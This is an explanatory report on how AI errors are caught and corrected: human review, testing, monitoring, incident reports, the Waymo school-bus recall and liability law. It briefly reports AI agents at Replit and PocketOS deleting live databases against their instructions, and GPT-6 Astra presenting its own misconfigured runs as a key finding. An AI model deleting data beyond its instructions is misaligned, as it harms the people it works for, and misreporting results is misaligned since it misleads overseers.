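The Swedish trial differed from the experiments with wrong advice in several ways. Nobody planted errors in the AI system. The radiologists were doing their usual work and had the original images as independent evidence. The AI also had a separate job, directing the radiologists' attention to the cases that needed it most, which fits the finding that dividing up the work gives better results. However, the trial compared whole screening programmes, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed. It also does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. They might have missed most of them and still done better overall, because the AI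 found cancers they would have overlooked.

The benefit to patients is also less certain than the detection rates suggest. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, but others may be treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

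### Where review has failed in practice

In the British visa investigation, voice recognition software flagged 97% of the English tests. That high rate warned reviewers that the software might be wrong, which they could not have learned from any single recording. The testing company, ETS, declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed. Hoffmann reports that they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests and classified all the others as questionable.

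The software flagged 97% of test-takers, so a flag was very weak evidence of cheating. If 10% of test-takers had cheated and the software had flagged all of them, the chance that a flagged person had cheated would still have been only about 10.3%. Hoffmann thinks that the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias and by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

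Invented court citations are much easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. In 2023 a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Such filings have since become common. The main tracker, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

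The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. More people now use AI, so this growth does not show that they are checking less carefully. The list also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that someone removed before filing. Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so the documents may have reached the court without a trained reviewer checking them.

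Court cases also show that human review can catch AI errors, though late. Judges and opposing lawyers have access to the real records, and the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Similarly, an outside academic who knew the subject noticed the invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government after it was published.

Drivers often have too little time to correct the errors of a driver assistance system. They have to watch the road and take over when necessary, but US investigators found many crashes in which the system handed control to the driver less than one second before impact, according to Hoffmann. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 28 metres in a second, and a driver needs most of that second to react. The handover came too late to work as a safeguard, although a driver who had paid attention throughout might have acted earlier.

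It is unclear what went wrong in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which would leave little time for checking unless many people shared the work, but this average does not show how long anyone spent on this target.

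### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day from a system with a 4% error rate will encounter about four errors a day. At a 0.4% error rate, the reviewer will encounter about two in a five-day week. Hoffmann notes that people are poor at passively watching a system for long periods. The operator of Uber's test car had sat through many uneventful trips before the fatal one, during which she was streaming a video.

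Even a fully attentive reviewer would miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd phrase in a report, is 50 times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If 4% of outputs are wrong, there are 24 right outputs for every wrong one, so the odds that an output with the sign is wrong are 50 to 24, a probability of 68%. If 0.4% are wrong, the odds are 50 to 249, a probability of 17%. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore overrule outputs with the sign when the error rate is 4% but accept them when it is 0.4%, which lets the wrong ones through.

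People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need, because people who accept a system's answers practise the task less. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* warns that over-reliance could weaken the ability to recognise skin diseases by sight. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study did not assign patients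 at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

If such a loss meant that the reviewer in the first row of the earlier table caught 30% of errors instead of 50%, 3.8% of decisions would be wrong after review, hardly better than the system's own 4%. The long-term problem may be greater for beginners. In the skin study, wrong advice misled medical students more than experienced doctors, and in the X-ray study it lowered accuracy more among students than among participants as a whole. A student who always works with AI may never get the practice that makes experienced colleagues harder to mislead.

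### Which faults can a reviewer see?

Some faults cause a visible mistake in a single output, but reviewers can find others only by comparing many cases, because each output looks reasonable on its own.

| Fault | Can one case reveal it? | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes | Looking up the source |
| Outdated voting rule | Yes | The current official rule |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Yes | The person's payslips |
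| Obstacle missing from an agent's report | Yes, but not from the report alone | The original files or an independent log |
| Undetected pedestrian | Yes | Enough time to act |
| Risk score based on spending instead of illness | No | The health of many patients with the same score |
| Preference for one group of applicants | Rarely | Many decisions, or matched pairs of applications |
| Software that flags almost everyone | No | The overall share of flags |
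| Chip that occasionally miscalculates | Rarely | Repeating the calculation on another chip |

Better conditions for review should help people catch faults that a single case can reveal. Reviewers are less likely to catch these faults when checking is laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A system that links each claim to the relevant passage in its source makes review easier than one that only lists references.

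Reviewing single cases more carefully is not enough to catch the other faults. In the résumé experiment, each participant saw only four sets of candidates. A fair process would favour the same group in all four about one time in eight, so a participant who noticed the pattern would have had little reason to suspect bias. It would favour the same group ten times in a row only about one time in 500. A recruiter who handles a few vacancies a year may never see enough cases to detect bias, but the company that runs the system has thousands.

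### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires them to stay aware of automation bias.

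For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. ETS also required two people to agree. But a second reviewer adds little if the system's output misleads both people in the same cases, just as a second AI model adds little if it shares the first one's errors.

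Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without a postponement, the duty would already apply.

Article 14 covers much of what a reviewer needs, and another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum for the share of correct outputs they may overrule. A company could give a reviewer an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether review reduces errors. The article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should require tests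 of human oversight. The Commission's own researchers reached a similar conclusion from their experiment with recruiters and bankers. Their report, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

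## What can testing and monitoring find that reviewers miss?

Testing and monitoring can reveal faults that show up only across many cases, such as a preference for one group of applicants. Testing checks a system on cases whose right answers the tester knows, usually before release, while monitoring tracks its results in real use. Neither can prove that a system never fails. A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, often a higher one than people expect.

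### What a clean test proves

If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and a system with that rate and a million uses a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

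Some industries need far lower rates than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Proving this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers therefore also analyse the design, which is much harder to do with a learned model.

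The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Asking a chatbot the same question 300 times mostly tests how it handles that one question. Even 300 different questions can mislead if they are all in English. If a tenth of users write in Spanish and get wrong answers 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the limit that the failure-free English test seemed to establish.

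A test's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer service simulation, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents were more accurate on the remaining tasks and also seemed better at judging their own work. When a faulty key marks a confident, correct answer wrong, the agent looks overconfident.

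Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so changing the model, its instructions or its tools means retesting whatever the change affects.

### Listing failures before they happen

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from hardware engineering. Before release, a team lists the ways in which each part could fail, with the cause, the effect and a control to prevent or limit the harm. Pan and colleagues, who adapt the method to AI, give the example of an assistant for maintenance technicians. It retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it. Part of an analysis of such an assistant might look like this:

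| Failure | Cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an outdated procedure | Old manuals are still in the search index | Technician tightens a bolt to the wrong torque | Block replaced manuals; show the issue date with each answer |
| Invents a step | The search timed out and the model answered anyway | Technician does something the manual does not support | Give no answer without a retrieved page |
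| Omits a warning | The model shortens long procedures | Technician works on live equipment | Copy warnings word for word from the manual |
| Describes the wrong machine | The question did not name the version | Technician fits an unsuitable part | Ask for the serial number first |

Testers can also base a test on each row. For the first, they can put an old manual in the index and see whether the assistant uses it. A technician who has never seen the new manual could not find this fault, even by reading the answer carefully.

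Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A rare failure that could kill someone (9 × 2 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 6 × 5) might both score 90, so a team should not rank failures by the product alone.

### Searching for hazards that nobody has listed

FMEA covers only failures that someone on the team thinks of. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies in road vehicles, also requires engineers to search for the ones nobody thought of. It divides driving situations into four groups, by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

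Engineers first describe what the system should do and where, then work out what harm could follow if it behaved wrongly. Next they look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that expose a limit of the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They can then improve the system or restrict its use, for example by not letting it drive in heavy rain, and test it again under the conditions they know about.

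Finding unknown hazards takes less predictable tests. Engineers drive long distances on public roads, generate random situations in simulation and study what happens to cars already in use. They can't test every situation, because just twelve features, such as the weather and the type of road, with five settings each, give 244 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, but a hazard may need three or more at once. For example, Uber's test car met a person pushing a bicycle, away from a crosswalk, at night.

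Engineers can use Turing's method, which also gives the lower bound on language models' errors about rare facts, to estimate the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type. If they have logged 5,000 unusual events and 150 of them are each the only one of their type, that chance is about 150/5,000, or 3%. The estimate depends on how finely they define the types, and a new type may turn out to be harmless.

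### Do hardware methods suit AI?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and similar methods are unsuitable for AI because they were designed for random hardware failures. Failures of software and learned models are systematic, so looking for a random failure rate does not uncover the design problem that causes them. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it can miss failures that arise from how the parts interact.

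The maintenance assistant illustrates the second point. Its search tool found a relevant document, and its language model may have summarised it correctly, yet the technician got the wrong procedure. The table above includes this failure only because it traces an answer from the manual to the technician. Pan and colleagues similarly extend FMEA to tools, people and organisations, so they and Khlaaf disagree less than it first appears. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the frequency scores, because any score from 1 to 10 would be a guess until a team has tested the system. The team can still usefully list an invented step as a possible failure before it knows how often that will happen.

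Khlaaf also separates safety from doing the intended job. An automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross into a lane if that would force other drivers to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A test that checks only whether the car reached the correct lane would miss a breach of the safety requirement.

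Khlaaf proposes that developers begin with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the maintenance assistant, this description could list the machines, manuals and languages it covers and say that only trained technicians may use it. Khlaaf considers the risks of a general chatbot intractable to assess without such limits, because it has so many possible uses. The 3/n rule also depends on these limits, because testers can't check whether their tests resemble actual use until someone has defined that use.

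### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

An average success rate may not show how consistently an agent completes each task. One agent might always complete the same 90% of tasks and always fail the rest, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each task is attempted five times, the first agent completes 90% of the tasks on all five attempts, and the second completes only about 59% on all five. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

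Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. They drew four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures, including these:

| Dimension | What it covers | How one score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way | $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks |
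| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, tool faults and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its success | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times their average severity |

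An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The overall reliability score excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a good average.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used the airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed parts of the tools and made the tools fail at random 20% of the time.

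Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Models often failed when repeating a task they had already completed, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

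Part of the slow progress in consistency comes from the formula, which counts always failing as perfectly consistent. An agent whose chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 80% is far more useful, but its consistency score stays the same. Raising that chance increases the score only above 50%. Users may therefore be better off despite the slow progress, but the higher success rate did not bring equally large gains in the other qualities people need from an agent that works alone.

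The safety results also rest on few tasks. An agent that broke no rule in any of the 26 airline tasks could still break one in up to 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times reduces this uncertainty less than running 130 different tasks would. Another language model judged the violations. The researchers also used only one set-up for each test, so the same models might do better or worse with different software around them.

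These models are older than the current leaders. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

In an earlier round in October, six models were given 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix each mistake. Meeting all the requirements is also much harder than meeting most of them, since a model with a 95% chance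 of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only 60% of the time.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, but checking the settings or rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

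Eleven tasks at one organisation can't show how well AI does office work in general. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, so the October results leave out a task that AI could already do.

### Watching error rates in use

Monitoring can detect changes that happen after testing, but a single overall error rate may hide them. If a system handles 2,000 cases a week, 100 of them from a small group, and normally gets 4% wrong, a rise to 12% in the small group's error rate raises the overall rate only to 4.4%. That is eight extra errors a week on top of the usual 80 or so, and chance alone moves the weekly total by about nine. It would take around 11 weeks of overall figures for the increase to stand out clearly. If the group's errors are tracked separately, the rise from about four a week to 12 is noticeable after the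 first week.

Monitoring many groups also produces false alarms. If a company checks 20 groups every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 52 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real problems. One compromise is to respond to a first alarm by examining more cases from that group.

All this requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Complaints are a poor guide, since people may not realise they received a wrong answer. Companies can instead thoroughly check a random sample of cases, including those the system did not flag, where errors would otherwise go unrecorded.

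Some changes are visible even before anyone knows the right answers, because the inputs look different. Lenders often measure this with the population stability index. They divide the inputs into bands and compare each band's share in the original data, $e_i$, with its current share, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

For example, if a hospital's patients were once 30% under 40, 40% aged 40 to 64 and 30% aged 65 or over, and those shares are now 20%, 35% and 45%, the index is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and a value above 0.25 is a large shift.

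The index can't detect distribution shift in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. When Minnesota changed who could witness an absentee ballot, voters could keep asking the same question even though the right answer had changed. Detecting that kind of shift requires comparing the system's answers with up-to-date ones. A shift in inputs may also do no harm if the model works equally well for the new cases, so an alarm shows where to check accuracy but doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

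### When should a system hand over a case?

A system that reports its confidence can abstain when that confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Unlike training a language model to admit ignorance, this lets the organisation that uses the system set the threshold itself. In an invented example, a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong:

| System's confidence | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
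| Above 95% | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Below 80% | 100 | 27 | 27% |

With a threshold of 80%, the system hands over 100 cases and makes 23 errors in the other 900, an error rate of 2.6%. With a threshold of 95%, it hands over 300 and makes 7 errors in the other 700, an error rate of 1%.

But people make mistakes on these cases too. If they decide independently and get 10% wrong, the lower threshold leaves 33 errors in total and the higher one leaves 37. The higher threshold triples the human work and leads to more errors, because the system was slightly more accurate than people on the 200 extra cases they receive. The best threshold is where the system and people are about equally likely to be wrong, unless some errors do more harm than others.

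Abstention may also help reviewers stay alert, because wrong answers are much more common among the cases handed over than among all cases.

A threshold can't catch errors that a system makes with full confidence, so it is useful only if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong. Good calibration doesn't ensure this. A system that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than that of older models. On GAIA, however, the newer models' confidence was not noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures, and for some of the latest models it was worse.

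A threshold can also affect groups differently. If a model has seen fewer examples from one group, it may be less confident about that group's cases and hand over more of them. People in that group could then get more accurate decisions but wait longer for them. An organisation should therefore monitor the share of cases handed over for each group as well as the error rate.

### What incident reports can show

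Incident reports help identify causes that tests missed. Rabanser and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data in 2026 had similar instructions. These two cases show that developers should test what an agent can delete, but they are too few to estimate how often agents delete data.

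Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out. If one agent has 30 reported incidents in 10 million tasks and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has fewer reports but more than three times the rate. Pan and colleagues call this denominator "exposure". Because incident databases seldom record it, the researchers use incident reports to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them. Automated cars are easier to compare when their operators record the miles driven.

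Even when the denominator is known, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of incidents that people report. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them can therefore appear less safe than one that doesn't. Incidents also come in clusters, as when one faulty update affects many customers. If 40 incidents are unrelated, the count typically varies by about six through chance alone. If they come from eight faults that cause five incidents each, it varies by about 14, so a rise from 40 to 50 could easily be due to chance.

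Reports about agents can contain more detail than reports about a single wrong answer, because an agent leaves a sequence of actions that investigators can follow. Pan and colleagues classify failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. The PocketOS case involved failures at all four levels. The model apparently misjudged what the deletion would affect, nothing made it check first, it went beyond its instructions, and the companies had left a powerful token where the model could access it. These details give other developers much more to fix than a report only that an AI had deleted a database.

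Pan and colleagues recommend logs that record an agent's tools, memory and permission checks, and registries that publish how many systems are in use and how many task-hours or tool calls they have completed. With both, researchers could estimate how often agents with a given permission cause damage and whether a new safeguard reduces the rate. Without the usage figures, a growing list of agent incidents could mean that agents are becoming less reliable or that more people are using them.

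## How are errors put right after they have done harm?

Correcting an AI error usually depends on the person it harmed, who has to notice the error, complain to the right organisation, get an explanation that they can dispute and obtain a new decision. The organisation must then change the system, or the error will recur. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If 40% suspect a mistake, a quarter of those complain and 60% of the complaints succeed, only 60 people get a new decision. Robodebt and the Arkansas care formula both kept producing the same errors despite many complaints, until legal challenges exposed them.

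### Noticing and contesting a decision

Errors are hardest to notice when people do not know that an organisation used an AI system. Someone whose hours of care suddenly fall can see that something has changed, but a job applicant sees only a rejection, which looks the same whether a recruiter or a program made the decision.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming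 majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Workday uses this to argue against the group claim, but it also shows how little applicants can learn from the outcome. Fewer than one in five of these employers had switched on a disputed feature. To find out whether the software scored a particular application, someone would need records that probably only the employer or Workday has.

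People who know that a system affected them need an explanation specific enough to challenge. A job applicant who is told "we counted two years of experience" can send proof of five, but one who is told only "you did not meet our criteria" has nothing specific to dispute. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest, and demand human intervention in, a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an employer can reply that a recruiter made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

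Reconsidering a decision requires new evidence, because running the same program on the same data will normally give the same answer. A successful appeal corrects only one case, and an organisation that treats every appeal separately may never look for a common cause.

### How developers repair a learned system

Because a learned model may have no faulty line of code to correct, developers have to use less direct repairs, often several at once:

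| Repair | What developers do | How the error can survive | What can go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Add corrected examples and adjust the parameters | The model handles a reworded case differently | Answers that were right change too |
| Filter | Block inputs or outputs that match a pattern | A filter for "paracetamol" misses "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug | The filter also blocks good advice about paracetamol |
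| Added rule | Override the model in a specified situation | The system does not recognise the situation | The rule conflicts with another rule |
| Withdrawal | Switch the system off or restore an earlier version | Some customers keep using the faulty version | Users lose what worked, or the earlier version's faults return |

Retraining can miss close variants and damage unrelated answers because a model uses the same parameters for many inputs. The simplest kind of learned model multiplies each feature of a case $x$ by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose its score for $x$ is one point too low. The smallest change in the parameters that corrects this also changes the score of any other case $x'$ by

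$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{x\cdot x}$$

If $x$ is (2, 1), the denominator is 5. A reworded version of the request, which the model represents as (0, 1), gains only 0.2 points, so most of the error remains. An unrelated case, (3, −1), gains a full point, although its score was already right. Large models are more complicated, but small changes to their parameters affect other cases in a similar way. The effect depends on how similar two cases are inside the model, which may differ from how similar they look to a person.

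Developers can reduce the damage by including old examples in the retraining. They also need to test the repaired model on many variants of the original failure and on tasks it used to do well.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Children may be crossing at such moments, and Texas and other states require drivers to stay stopped.

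Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature did not cause this behaviour until an update dated 20 August improved how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

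Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. All of them had the new software by the time Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, so none had to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

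The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that there had been five violations since Waymo reported the update on 5 November, though some of those cars may not have received it. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving when pupils travel, but Waymo did not agree.

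In early December the two sides tested two Waymo cars with seven school buses in a four-hour session. A test this short can't rule out a rare fault, though it can find an obvious one. Even if each car had stopped correctly for a bus once a minute, those 480 successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 for the school year. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* quotes Waymo as replying that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

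At least one of the later violations happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. A rule about staying stopped for a bus with active signals can't help if the assistant tells the system there is no such bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the violation was not limited to driverless cars.

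In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, but the repair may still have had an effect, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were ten incidents in the two months before a repair and 15 in the following year, most would have happened afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.25. Outsiders can't compare the actual rates because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

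Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That suggests an improvement, but a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation, and few school buses run in the summer. The public evidence shows that violations continued into 2026, but not whether or when they stopped.

### Who pays?

Repairing a system does not compensate the people it has already harmed. Whether they can get money depends on the type of harm and on whom they can hold responsible.

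In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, which made the error much easier to prove. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere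 because the same company ran the chatbot and gave the answer.

Responsibility is harder to settle when one company makes the software and another uses it. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to reject nationwide groups of claimants that could include millions of people, and to break up the existing group of claimants alleging age discrimination. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. If Workday wins these motions, many applicants would have to sue separately, and few could afford an expert to examine the software.

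### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, rewrites European Union product liability law so that software counts as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. This includes AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, though a major update can make an old product count as a new one.

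EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for all member states to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

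The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the claimant has to show only that it was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can dispute any of these points.

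The directive covers only some of the harm that functional failures cause:

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective automated car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A defective program destroys someone's private photographs | Yes, for the financial loss, if free recovery is impossible |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No, because the data is for professional use |
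| A chatbot's wrong refund rule costs a traveller money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Biased software rejects a job applicant | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

People with the last three types of harm would have to claim under another law. It is less certain whether someone injured by a false medical answer could claim under the directive. The directive covers this type of injury, but information does not count as a product, so a court would have to decide whether the defect lay in the chatbot or only in what it wrote.

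### When nobody could have predicted the error

A company pays for harm under fault liability only if it was careless, but under strict liability it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The two rules differ most when a careful developer could not have predicted the error.

The best argument for strict liability is that somebody must bear the loss, and the victim could do even less to prevent it than the developer. The developer also profits from the system and can spread the cost across its users. If an unforeseeable defect causes one injury per million uses and each injury costs €500,000, compensation adds 50 cents to the cost of each use. Under fault liability, the victim would bear the whole €500,000. The directive's preamble likewise states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

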